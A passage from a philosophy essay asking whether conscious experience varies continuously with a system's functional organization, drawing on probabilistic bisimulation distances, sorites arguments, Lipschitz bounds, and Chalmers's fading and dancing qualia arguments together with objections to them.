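|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.632 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
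| 0.001 | 1 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 1.000 |

For any fixed horizon, or any fixed discount below 1, the distance falls to 0 as the chance of leaving does. But if that chance is held at any value above 0, the distance approaches 1 as the horizon lengthens or the discount approaches 1. With a one-in-a-million chance at each step, leaving is very unlikely within a hundred steps but more likely than not within a million.

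Jaeger and colleagues proved that discounting restores continuity quite generally, provided that the errors change existing probabilities without adding or removing transitions. They also showed a drawback, using systems that behave identically for *k* steps and then differ. As *k* grows, the discounted distance approaches zero, while the difference in what the systems eventually do stays just as large. With *r* at 0.99, a copy that behaves perfectly until it is certain to fail at step 1,000 has a distance from the original of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. That is less than half the distance of the copy that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. If a step lasts a millisecond, discounting ranks a copy that breaks down after one second as a better match than one that would run for about 17 minutes on average.

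Jaeger and colleagues proved that this conflict can't be avoided entirely, because no distance meets two requirements at once. The first is that the distance be continuous in the transition probabilities. The second is that a small distance guarantee, with one bound for all cases, that the two systems give nearly the same probability to every pattern of behavior over a finite stretch, however long. They did find a distance that meets both requirements if the guarantee may vary from pattern to pattern. It is a weighted average of the differences between the systems over all properties expressible in a standard temporal logic. They concede that its values mean little if the weights are arbitrary, which was also a problem for abstraction errors.

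### Counting only the error per step

Another approach relaxes bisimulation itself. In an ε-bisimulation, paired states have the same label, and whatever one can do in a step, the other can match with a probability at most ε lower. The ε-distance between two states is the smallest ε for which an ε-bisimulation pairs them, or the lower limit of such values if there is no smallest.

*ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais 2025) illustrates this with a communication channel that loses each message with probability ε. Its ε-distance from a perfect channel is ε, which fits the intuition that a slightly imperfect implementation is close to its specification. But the undiscounted bisimilarity distance is 1, because the chance of sending *n* messages without a loss falls toward 0 as *n* grows. In the second coin example, the ε-distance is *e*, with no jump.

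The ε-distance stays continuous because it does not accumulate errors. But it also cannot distinguish a device that has a one-in-a-thousand risk of failing only when someone switches it on from one that has that risk at every step forever. Both are at ε-distance 0.001 from a device with no risk of failure, even though the first will almost certainly never fail and the second is certain to fail eventually. The bisimilarity distance from the risk-free device is 0.001 for the first and 1 for the second.

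A small ε-distance does limit how much the behavior of two systems can differ over a finite time. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the probability of any pattern of labels over *k* steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*, and that no smaller bound holds in every case. They also express this as a guessing game in which a secret fair coin toss selects one of the two systems, and an observer watches its labels and guesses which it is. If the patterns differ in probability by at most *f*, the best observer is right with probability at most 1/2 + *f*/2. For the leaky loop with *e* at 0.001, the best observer is right 55 percent of the time after a hundred steps and 82 percent after a thousand.

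### From small errors in parts to differences in the whole

By these measures, whether a silicon brain made of nearly perfect chips has nearly the same organization as the original depends on the number of chips and how far into the future the two are compared. If a brain has a billion chips, and each independently goes wrong once in a trillion steps, some chip goes wrong about once in a thousand steps. If the labels list every chip, the whole brain then behaves like the leaky loop with *e* at 0.001. Its distance from the original is 1 with no limit on the future, and about 0.095 with a horizon of a hundred steps.

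Much of this severity comes from treating labels as all or nothing, so that one misfiring neuron counts as much as total failure. Desharnais mentions work that starts instead from a graded distance between labels. If that distance were the share of components that are wrong, a single misfire would initially add one part in a billion, and its total effect would depend on what followed. An error that the rest of the brain corrects in the next few steps adds little, while one that sets off a seizure can add a lot. This seems a better guide to organization than a simple count of errors, but it again raises the question of which distance between states, if any, is relevant to experience.

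### Whether a present experience could depend on an unlimited future

It is hard to believe that how a person's headache feels now depends on what their brain would do in a thousand years, but a functionalist who used the undiscounted distance to measure differences in experience might seem committed to that claim.

The functionalist can reply that the distance depends only on the current state and the transition probabilities, which are facts about what the system is disposed to do now, not about what actually happens later. Two devices with the same leak are at distance 0 from each other even if one leaks tomorrow and someone scraps the other before it leaks.

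This answers the worry about the actual future, but the undiscounted distance is still a poor guide to experience. A one-in-a-trillion leak is a tiny difference in a system's present dispositions, but the distance treats it as the largest possible difference because it allows endless chances for the leak to show. Brains also change all the time as synapses strengthen and weaken, so a brain at noon and the same brain a minute later presumably have slightly different transition probabilities. That could put them at distance 1 even when started in matching states. If differences in experience followed this distance, everyone's experience should be changing as drastically as possible from minute to minute, but nobody notices such changes.

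So a functionalist has good reason to limit how many future steps the comparison covers, but the horizon has to be long enough for differences in organization to affect the result. A horizon of zero steps compares only the current labels, so a frozen duplicate of a brain would match the original. With a horizon of a few steps, an input has little time to affect the rest of the system, and a device that ignores most of its inputs may still count as similar.

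A transition table has steps but no durations, which is a problem if the horizon is set to about the length of an experience, say a second for a twinge of pain. A copy that runs a thousand times slower than a brain can have the same table, but a one-second horizon would cover only a thousandth as many of its steps. Counting the horizon in steps avoids this problem but makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides up time. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) raises a related objection, that shared formal transition structure may be too weak a basis for consciousness because it leaves out timing and dynamics.

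A functionalist could try to base the limit on the system's own causal organization, for example on how long its present state affects its later ones. But in a brain some of these effects fade within milliseconds and others, such as memories, last for decades, so the functionalist would still have to say which of them matter to the brain's present experience.

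## What it means for experience to vary continuously with organization

The claim that experience varies continuously with organization requires a measure of how much two organizations differ and a measure of how much two experiences differ. Transition tables provide only the measure for organizations.

### Distances between colors

Philosophers usually begin with color, because people largely agree about which colors look alike. Orange looks more like red than like green, so a map of color experience should put orange nearer to red. The most familiar map has three dimensions, for hue, saturation (how vivid a color is) and brightness, and each point stands for a possible experience of one shade. Such a map is called a state-space, or similarity space, and there are others for sounds, smells and felt locations.

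*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) sets out the standard requirements for representing qualities as points in a space. Each quality has exactly one point, points farther apart represent less similar qualities, and two points are at distance 0 only if the qualities are identical in experience. The distance between two points must be the same in both directions, and going through a third point must never be shorter than going directly.

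The numbers could come from simple comparisons. A researcher picks a reference shade, asks people which of two others looks less like it, and orders the shades by their answers. The distance between two shades is the number of steps between them. But Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that such numbers describe anything in experience itself. People experience two shades as more or less alike, but not as seven units apart.

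These requirements leave open whether experience can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose a distance between shades meets them, and we add 1 to the distance between every two different shades. The new distances rank all pairs in the same order and still meet every requirement. Yet no two different shades are now closer than 1, so a fade from red to orange that was continuous on the old distance is a series of jumps on the new one. Kleiner and Ludwig make the related point that any set of qualities fits both a discrete and a non-discrete mathematical structure, so meeting the axioms cannot show which structure experience has. Anyone who says experience varies continuously must therefore assume, in addition to any ranking of similarities, that differences in experience can be arbitrarily small.

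### Whether smooth experiences are continuous

Introspection seems to support this assumption, since we notice no breaks in a cloudless sky or a slowly rising pitch. The philosopher Andrew Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that this evidence is compatible with the opposite view.

In a continuous state-space, as on the real number line, there is always another point between any two, so no point has a next neighbor. In a discrete state-space, every point is isolated, meaning that there is some distance around it within which no other point lies. Lee models discrete state-spaces as graphs, collections of points joined by edges. Two points are adjacent if a single edge joins them, and the distance between any two points is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

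A continuous state-space doesn't guarantee a continuous experience. Television static might contain every shade in a continuous range, with the shades scattered at random across the screen. Lee therefore defines continuity for one feature of an experience with respect to another, such as color with respect to location in the visual field. The locations must form a continuous range, and it must be possible to make the change in color as small as one likes by making the shift in location small enough.

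Lee calls the discrete counterpart of continuity contiguity. An experience of color is contiguous if adjacent locations always have the same shade or adjacent shades. Among whole numbers, the sequence 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 is contiguous, while 1, 3, 5, 7 is not because it skips values. Lee proposes that an experience is gappy when it leaves out values in between. Hearing the note C followed directly by F sharp is gappy because it skips the notes between them. A contiguous experience of color leaves out nothing, because no shade lies between two adjacent shades, so it can be both smooth and discrete.

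Lee argues that an experience can be discrete without feeling discrete, because experiences can have features that go unnoticed. For example, a visual experience with exactly 743 colors has a prime number of colors, but nobody would notice that. Comparing discrete experience to pixels on a screen is misleading, because people notice the jump from one pixel to the next only if they can also see the shades in between.

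Lee finds some introspective support for the discrete view. People can distinguish only finitely many qualities within an experience, so if a smoothly varying experience contains infinitely many, introspection reveals 0 percent of them. This should trouble anyone who expects introspection to reveal most of an experience, but others can easily accept it, just as they accept that a thermometer distinguishes only finitely many temperatures.

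Lee's definitions concern how colors depend on locations within a single experience. Functionalists need a function that maps the organizations of different systems to their experiences. The definitions also apply to that function, but the introspective evidence does not. People can't tell from how smooth the sky looks to them how it would look to someone with a slightly different brain.

### Four things that could change

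A small change in organization could affect experience in at least four ways. First, it could change the character of the experience. For example, a copy of a brain might see tomatoes as slightly more orange than the original does. Similarity spaces describe changes of this kind.

There could also be less experience overall. Some philosophers deny that this makes sense because they think that a system either has experience or lacks it, and that experience does not come in degrees. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that the main objections to degrees fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, but that most theories imply that it does. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz defend the related claim that it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another.

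A change could also make it indeterminate whether the system is conscious at all. This is different from having a low degree of consciousness, and neither implies the other. A car going one mile an hour is determinately moving, even though it is moving very slowly. Conversely, a club's badly drafted rules may leave it indeterminate whether somebody is a member, even though membership doesn't come in degrees. So even if Lee is right that consciousness comes in degrees, a barely conscious creature could still be determinately conscious.

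Finally, the number of experiences could change, for example if a brain gradually split into two subjects. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* argues that the number need not be a determinate whole number.

These can differ within a single theory. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and collaborators, calculates a system's experience from its parts, their transition probabilities and its current state. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, give the theory a general form in which each experience has an intensity, a number from 0 upward, and a quality, which is what remains when the intensity is set aside. The theory locates experience in whichever part of the system is most integrated. Integration is roughly how much difference cutting that part in two would make.

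The intensity of experience can vary continuously with organization while its character changes abruptly. Suppose that, of two overlapping parts of a brain, only the more integrated one is conscious, and its level of integration determines how intense its experience is. If their levels are 5.01 and 5.00, a tiny alteration can reverse their order. The highest level hardly changes, so the intensity hardly changes either. But a different part of the brain is now conscious, and its experience may have a very different character.

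### Identical experience within a margin

The most convenient principle for a functionalist would be that slight differences in organization make no difference to experience. On this principle, which we can call tolerance, there is some margin ε such that any two systems within distance ε of each other have identical experiences. A good enough copy of a brain would then feel exactly what the original feels.

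Tolerance fails if small steps connect a conscious system to an unconscious one. Write *d*(*x*, *y*) for the distance between the organizations of *x* and *y*, and take a chain of systems *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ in which each is within ε of the next. Tolerance implies that

E(*x*₀) = E(*x*₁), E(*x*₁) = E(*x*₂), and so on up to E(*x*ₙ).

Identity is transitive, so E(*x*₀) = E(*x*ₙ). If *x*₀ is conscious and *x*ₙ is not, this is a contradiction.

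Such chains are easy to describe for probabilistic automata. One table describes a conscious brain. A second table has the same components, but each always stays in its current state, like a mark on a rock. The two can be mixed by giving the brain's probabilities a weight of 1 − *t* and the rock's a weight of *t*, and every mixture is also a valid table. A chip could follow a mixed table by tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide whether to behave like its neuron or stay in its current state.

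Let the distance between two tables be the largest difference between corresponding probabilities. As *t* goes from 0 to 1 in *n* equal steps, the distance between each table and the next is at most 1/*n*. With a margin of 1 percent, 100 steps are therefore enough to get from the brain to the rock, and a smaller margin requires more steps. Anyone who thinks that the brain is conscious and the rock is not must reject tolerance on this distance, however small the margin.

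This argument has the same form as the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, restate the paradox for any system that responds to stimuli. They prove that three assumptions are inconsistent: that the stimulus alone fixes the response, that close enough stimuli get the same response (tolerance), and that chains of close stimuli connect some pair with different responses. If we replace stimuli with organizations and responses with experiences, organizational invariance provides the first assumption and the mixtures provide the third, so tolerance must be rejected. *From Real Analysis to the Sorites* (2025) stresses that versions of the paradox that use real numbers depend on a suitable map from the things in question to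 numbers, which the weight *t* provides here.

A functionalist could try to defend tolerance by letting the margin vary from system to system. The chain argument then no longer works as it stands, because the margins might shrink along the chain, and steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov illustrate this with a man who sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into those close to 1 and those not close to 1. If his cutoff counts as close to 1, every number below it has a margin within which his answer stays the same, and steps within those margins never reach the cutoff.

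The weaker principle still fails, because it requires a margin for the system at the cutoff too. Call a weight *t* safe if every mixture from 0 up to *t* has the same experience as the original brain. Let *v* be the least number that no safe weight exceeds. Experience stays the same within some margin around *v*. That margin includes a safe weight, so the mixture at *v* has the brain's experience. If *v* were less than 1, the margin would also include weights greater than *v*, and these would be safe, which contradicts the definition of *v*. So *v* is 1, and the rock has the brain's experience.

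Refusing to put numbers on differences in organization wouldn't avoid the theorem either, because *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (2016) gives a version that uses no distances. It requires only that each point have some sets of points that count as its vicinities. If two connected points have different values, then at least one point has no vicinity on which the value stays the same.

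### Continuity and yes-or-no facts

Continuity is a weaker condition than tolerance because it allows small changes in organization to bring small changes in experience. For any limit on the change in experience, however strict, each system must have a margin of organizational change within which its experience changes by less than that limit.

Even this condition is too strong for a yes-or-no fact. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is conscious and 0 if it is not, and suppose *c* is continuous. Then each system has a margin within which *c* changes by less than 1/2. Since *c* is always 0 or 1, it does not change at all within that margin. The proof about safe weights then applies to *c* in place of experience, so *c* must have the same value for the brain and the rock.

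The textbook *The Classification Theorem for Compact Surfaces And A Detour On Fractals* (2008) proves that a space is connected exactly when every function that is constant near each point is constant everywhere. A connected space is one that does not divide into two separate open regions. So if a space of organizations is connected, and consciousness is a yes-or-no property that depends continuously on organization, then either all of the organizations are conscious or none are.

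Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, presents four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary, or consciousness is vague and has borderline cases. He defends the last. The theorem rules out a fifth option, in which some systems are conscious and others are not, it is always determinate which are conscious, and there is no abrupt change between the two.

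This doesn't count against continuity in what an experience is like. As a kettle heats up, the water's temperature varies continuously, but whether it is above 50 degrees does not. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, separates what makes an entity feel some way at all from what it feels like to be that entity. A functionalist can hold that what it feels like varies continuously among conscious systems, and explain separately where feeling begins.

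### Fading to nothing

Intensity can fall continuously to zero even though the presence of experience ends sharply. Suppose that, along the path from the brain to the rock, the intensity is

*I*(*t*) = 1 − 2*t* for *t* up to 0.5, and *I*(*t*) = 0 after that.

The intensity of experience falls without jumping, yet the system has some experience at every weight below 0.5 and none from 0.5 onward. The path has a first unconscious system, at exactly 0.5, but no last conscious one, because for any weight below 0.5 there is a slightly higher one at which experience is fainter but still present. Similarly, a car rolling to a stop slows smoothly until, at some instant, it is no longer moving.

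A sharp edge therefore need not involve a great loss. In this example, the experience just before the edge is so faint that crossing it removes almost nothing. With suddenly disappearing qualia, by contrast, a rich experience vanishes at one tiny step, so its intensity jumps. If experience has a least possible intensity above zero, as a discrete view would allow, the final step removes that amount.

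A similarity space can represent such a fade as a path only if it has a place for the absence of experience. Color space has no such place, since even black is a color that people see. The experience space that Kleiner and Tull describe for integrated information theory can represent absence, because it pairs each quality with an intensity that may be 0. For qualities *q* and *q*′ with intensities *r* and *s*, the classical version of the theory uses the distance *r* × δ(*q*, *q*′), where δ is the distance between the qualities. This distance helps in calculating integration, but it can't measure fading, because two experiences with the same quality are at distance 0 even if one has intensity 1 and the other has intensity 0.

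A distance better suited to fading adds the difference in intensity:

*D* = |*r* − *s*| + min(*r*, *s*) × δ(*q*, *q*′).

If δ runs from 0 to 1, *D* meets the usual requirements for a distance. Differences in character contribute less to *D* as the fainter of the two experiences fades, and at zero intensity all the qualities merge into a single point, which represents having no experience. Fading completely from an intensity of 1 covers a distance of 1.

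### Limiting how fast experience changes

Continuity places no constraint on how experience varies among automata with finite, deterministic tables. If distance is the number of entries on which two tables differ, any two different tables are at least 1 apart, so no other table lies within distance 1/2 of a given table. Every function from such tables to experiences is therefore continuous. The correct ring could have a rich experience and both faulty copies could have none without violating continuity.

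Lee faces the same problem with an experience of red, green and blue at three isolated locations, which trivially fits the mathematical definition of continuity. He deals with it by also requiring the locations to form a continuous range. That solution doesn't work here, because the function's inputs are the finite tables themselves.

Continuity is also a weak condition on probabilistic tables. Suppose the intensity stays at 1 until *t* reaches 0.3, then falls steadily to 0 over the next trillionth. This is continuous, but a copy of a system at *t* = 0.3 could have no experience even though its *t* is only one trillionth higher.

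A functionalist who expects near-isomorphs to have similar experiences therefore needs to limit how fast experience can change:

*D*(E(*x*), E(*y*)) ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The number *K* is the greatest change in experience allowed per unit of difference in organization.

Long chains of small steps don't refute this principle as they do tolerance, because it allows small differences in experience to add up. Over *n* steps of size ε, the experience can change by up to *nK*ε. The brain and the rock are at most 1 apart in organization, so if their experiences are also 1 apart, *K* must be at least 1. If *K* is 2, no step in a chain of 1,000 equal steps from the brain to the rock changes the experience by more than 0.002.

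The principle has little content unless the functionalist also says how large *K* is. The table for the two-part device has 24 entries, so if distance is the share of entries changed, altering one entry moves the table 1/24. If no two experiences are more than 1 apart, every function from such tables to experiences satisfies the condition with *K* = 24, including one on which a single wrong entry removes all experience. A useful *K* has to be well below 24.

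Lee's notion of contiguity suggests a natural bound when experiences are also discrete. Two tables are joined by an edge if they differ in one entry, and adjacent tables must have the same experience or adjacent ones. Two tables *n* edges apart then have experiences at most *n* edges apart, because each edge on a path between the tables changes the experience by at most one edge. This is the Lipschitz condition with *K* = 1 and distances counted in edges. It would still be a substantive assumption, since one entry might matter far more than another.

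The size of *K* also depends on the scale used to measure experience. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that multiplying all distances between qualities by a constant gives another distance that fits the standard requirements equally well. This rescaling changes *K* but not whether there is a bound.

Replacing each distance between experiences with its square root can remove the bound. Suppose that on the old scale the difference in experience always equals the difference in organization, so that *K* is 1. On the new scale, the experiences keep the same ranking of similarities and still vary continuously with organization. But a difference in organization of 0.000001 now corresponds to a difference in experience of 0.001, a thousand times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as the differences shrink. So a claim that change is bounded has a definite meaning only relative to a particular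 scale for experience, and judgments about which experiences are more alike don't provide one.

### From physical parts to organization to experience

Engineers can change a system's organization only by adjusting physical parameters such as voltages and materials. On the functionalist view, experience therefore depends on these parameters in two steps. The parameters *p* determine the organization O(*p*), which determines the experience E(O(*p*)). If both steps are continuous, experience varies continuously with the parameters. But if a small change in the parameters makes the organization jump, experience can jump too, even if it varies continuously with organization.

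When a voltage in a chip slips from 2.51 to 2.49, crossing the cutoff between 1 and 0, an entry in the chip's table flips. If voltages vary continuously and organizations are finite tables, such a flip must happen somewhere unless the table never changes, because nothing can move continuously between isolated points. The same is true of yes-or-no facts. Experience can then vary continuously with the voltage only if every flip leaves the experience unchanged. A bound on how much experience can change with organization keeps the change in experience from a flip small if the distance between organizations counts one flipped entry as a small difference.

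Noise can remove this kind of jump. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine a big, rusty balance with two pans and ask whether adding one atom could tip it. Near the balance point its behavior becomes a matter of chance, so an extra atom could very slightly raise the probability of its tipping to one side, even though it seems absurd that something so crude could be that sensitive. Similarly, a noisy chip near its cutoff might read a voltage as 1 on 52 percent of occasions, and on 51 percent after the voltage drops slightly. A probabilistic table records those percentages, so the organization changes only slightly.

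The jump returns if experience depends only on which outcome is more probable. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov note that rounding every probability to 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 1/2, recreates the sharp boundary that the probabilities had removed. A jump can also come from how organization is measured, as with the undiscounted bisimilarity distance.

*Mind is uncountable*, an online essay, skips the middle step and proposes that mental change depends continuously on physical change. Its formal version requires only that, for any size of mental change, some physical change produces a smaller mental change. This is weaker than continuity, which requires that, starting from any system, every small enough physical change has a small effect. Suppose the intensity of an experience declines gradually as a voltage changes, then drops from 0.4 to 0 at a single voltage. The essay's condition can still hold,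 because physical changes away from that voltage can have arbitrarily small effects, but continuity fails at the drop.

If someone turned a dial and an experience suddenly vanished, experience could still vary continuously with organization, because the organization might also have changed abruptly at that setting. To refute the functionalist's claim of continuity, one would have to show that organization changed only slightly while experience changed a great deal.

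## The gradual replacement argument when every part is copied exactly

Experience might also change while organization stays exactly the same, if it depends partly on what the system is made of. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the philosopher Ned Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar describe him as tentatively favoring a biological theory, on which something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, is essential to having any experience. If so, a silicon system with exactly the same functional organization as a brain could think and talk just as the original does and feel nothing.

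Chalmers has two arguments against this view, both of which involve imagining that parts of a brain are replaced with perfect copies. He uses the fading qualia argument to try to show that any functional isomorph of a conscious system is conscious, and the dancing qualia argument to try to show that its experiences also have the same character as the original system's.

### From a person to Robot

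Chalmers supposes that he has a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no experience at all. He is watching a loud basketball game with a throbbing headache, and Robot is in the corresponding state. Chalmers then describes a series of systems between the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. It converts the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital form, computes what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. In the second, two chips joined by an ordinary digital link replace two neighboring neurons. The region of chips keeps growing, with converters only at its edge, until no neurons are left. If glia turn out to matter, chips replace them too.

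Each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so functional organization stays the same throughout the series and only the material changes. By contrast, the transition table changed at every step in the series of mixtures between a brain and a rock.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, although it is a functional isomorph of a conscious person.
2. A series of functional isomorphs connects the person to Robot, and each differs from the next by one neuron.
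3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but badly wrong about its own experience.
6. No conscious and rational system is that wrong.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experience.

Chalmers defends premise 4 by saying that a sudden loss would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. To support premise 5, he describes a system halfway along the series, called Joe. Where the original person sees bright red, hears the roar of a crowd and has a headache, Joe sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a mild twinge. Joe has also lost many distinctions between shades, because losing them all at one step would be another sudden disappearance.

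Joe says none of this, because his organization is the same as the original's. He praises the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judgment depends only on how a system functions, he also judges that his experience is vivid. He is wrong about nearly everything he feels and has no way of finding out.

Premise 6 generalizes from familiar cases, in which conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can usually judge their own experiences accurately. Chalmers grants that a being like Joe is logically possible, and his argument concerns only what is plausible in our world. Robot is not an exception to the premise, because if Robot feels nothing, there is arguably nobody there to be wrong.

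Some theorists seem committed to accepting cases like Joe's. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an argument by Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, implies that consciousness would fade as digital parts replaced neurons. In the paper's example, the patient believes the theory. He would keep insisting that he was conscious, even though the theory implied that he was not.

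### Ordinary fading and heaps of sand

Experience does sometimes fade. Chalmers mentions falling asleep and the evolutionary chain from people back to trilobites. But in these cases function changes too. A drowsy person does not judge that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog whose color experience is less rich than ours also discriminates fewer colors. The argument therefore counts only against fading that leaves function unchanged, and does not rule out fading in a replacement whose chips are inexact.

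Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites, though its series of tiny steps may make it look like one. In a sorites about Robot, one would claim that replacing one neuron never turns a conscious system into an unconscious one, and apply this claim billions of times. Chalmers says that a sorites gets its force from treating a continuum as a sharp division. He allows that experience might form a continuum, and he gives a separate reason for rejecting the cases in the middle.

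He is right about the form of the argument, since none of its premises is a tolerance principle, which would require nearby systems to have identical experiences. As Mogensen observes, the argument even allows one neuron to make the difference between very faint experience and none. But it assumes that a system in the middle determinately has some faded experience. Mogensen rejects this assumption because it may instead be indeterminate whether the system still has its original experience.

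### Whether Joe could be so wrong

In John Searle's version of the replacement, you realize that you are going blind as the chips take over. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. On this description, your beliefs about your experience are true and only your behavior misleads people, so premise 5 is false.

Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for these new beliefs. A belief has to show up somewhere in a system's functioning, even if it never affects behavior. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle does not think the chips are having the new thoughts. The person's thoughts would have to change from enjoying a game to panicking with no change in functioning anywhere.

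This is a good answer to Searle but not to Block. As Pautz and Stoljar explain, Block thinks that intelligence and belief depend on computation and function, and only experience depends on biology. He can therefore agree that Joe has all the usual beliefs and add that many of them are false.

People are sometimes massively wrong about their own experience, as in Anton syndrome, where blind people insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone and shows no sign of confabulation. This reply limits premise 6 to systems whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired, so we need to know whether Joe's mechanisms are unimpaired.

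Mogensen reports Block's objection that the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, which it is natural to call a pathology. Chalmers had said that Joe's processes work as well as the original's because the two are isomorphs. But this assumes that functional organization settles whether a process is healthy, which Block says begs the question against anyone who thinks that what a system is made of matters. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, but suspects that someone could repair it, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case.

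Some theories of consciousness allow errors about one's own experience without any pathology. Mogensen points to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's view that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. This activity need not be available for report, even in a healthy person, so if Lamme is right, people may often have experiences they cannot report. But overlooking some experiences is a much smaller failure than Joe's, because he attends to the colors, the noise and the pain and is wrong about all of them.

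### Whom the argument could persuade

A different objection, from Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), concerns the people the argument is supposed to convince. They have not yet decided whether Robot is conscious, so they must doubt Robot's own statement that it is, or they would not need an argument. If Robot is unconscious, a system somewhat earlier in the series may well be unconscious too, so they should also doubt that system's statements. A system slightly earlier still may have faded experience, and it makes exactly the same statements.

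These people could start by trusting the original person and extend that trust forward along the series, or start by distrusting Robot and extend the distrust backward. Schwitzgebel thinks nothing in the argument shows which is right, or how far to extend either. He and David Billy Udell had earlier made a similar criticism of Susan Schneider's chip test, in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons while the person checks for any loss of consciousness.

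Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's introspection would fail. Suppose, as a simplification, that one part of the brain does all the introspecting, by querying other parts and reading their replies. If a surgeon replaces the visual areas with perfect chips, the introspecting part will get the same replies as before, whether or not the chips support any experience of red. Replacing the introspecting part as well would not reveal a difference, since its copy would produce the same judgments.

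Chalmers has an answer to the first half of this objection. Premise 6 is about conscious beings, so the reason it gives for trusting a system with faded experience does not apply to Robot. But the evidence for the premise comes from creatures with wholly biological brains, where the signals that introspection uses have always come from living tissue. A biological theorist can say that this is why those signals are reliable. On that theory, we should expect errors like Joe's in a brain that is partly silicon.

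So premise 6 gives anyone who takes the biological view seriously little reason to reject it. The remaining consideration is simplicity, since Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if the person, Robot and every system between them were conscious and right about their experience. He also favors a conclusion like Chalmers's, but for a different reason. He thinks it unlikely that, of all the sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, humans are among a lucky few with the right material for consciousness.

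### Switching between two circuits

The fading qualia argument leaves open what an isomorph's experience is like. The isomorph might be conscious but see blue where the original sees red. Systems partway through the replacement might then see intermediate colors. They would not be badly wrong about anything, because they would be right when they claimed to see a vivid color or to notice a difference between two shades.

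To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages, each of which replaces another tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different, he says, that nobody could get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps. At least one stage must therefore bring a noticeable change. Suppose that we can measure differences in experience, and that an attentive person notices any difference greater than θ. If *D* is the difference between red and blue, the ten changes must add up to at least *D*, so one of them is at least *D*/10. That change is noticeable if

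*D* > 10θ.

So there are two isomorphs that differ in no more than a tenth of their material but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, we can suppose that the second, Bill, sees blue where the first sees red. Surgeons give the first person a copy of Bill's silicon circuit as a backup, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. A switch determines which of the two affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states.

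When someone flips the switch, the person becomes almost exactly like Bill, and an apple that looked red now looks blue. Flipping it back and forth makes the apple's apparent color alternate between red and blue. But the person's functional organization develops just as it would have if nobody had touched the switch, so the person shows no surprise, doesn't exclaim and forms no new judgment. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a fully attentive person could be unable to notice such a large change. The same reasoning applies to absent qualia, except that experience switches between vivid and faint.

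In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument more powerful than the fading qualia argument, because the change in experience it describes is immediate and striking. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to regard the fading qualia argument as stronger.

Chalmers adds that if material could make such a difference, our own experiences might be shifting back and forth all the time. The molecules in a brain change constantly, and evolution would not be expected to keep their non-functional properties stable. He sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should matter if these changes do not. A biological theorist can reply that replacing one water molecule with another leaves a neuron a living cell with the same chemistry, while replacing the neuron with a chip does not. This reply works only if the theorist can say which chemical properties matter and why the ordinary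 changes do not affect them.

### Whether anyone would notice the switch

People do miss large changes in what they see. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, describes experiments on change blindness, in which viewers often fail to notice a change in a picture if it coincides with a screen flicker or an eye movement. But they can find the change if they know where to look. The person with the switch, by contrast, could stare at the apple, knowing when its color was due to change, and still notice nothing.

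Schwitzgebel thinks this failure is no more surprising than Joe's. If a device between you and a red tree changed the tree's light so that your eyes received exactly what they would from a green tree, you would judge the tree to be green, however good your eyesight. Introspection fails in the same way here, because the switch changes the experience but preserves every signal that a judgment about the experience could use.

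van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, make a different criticism. They distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. They call the whole system with the neural circuit connected CarboBob, and the one with the silicon circuit SiliBob. CarboBob's experience of the apple is red and SiliBob's is blue, so one can speak of a change of experience. It does not follow that either system experiences the apple as changing color.

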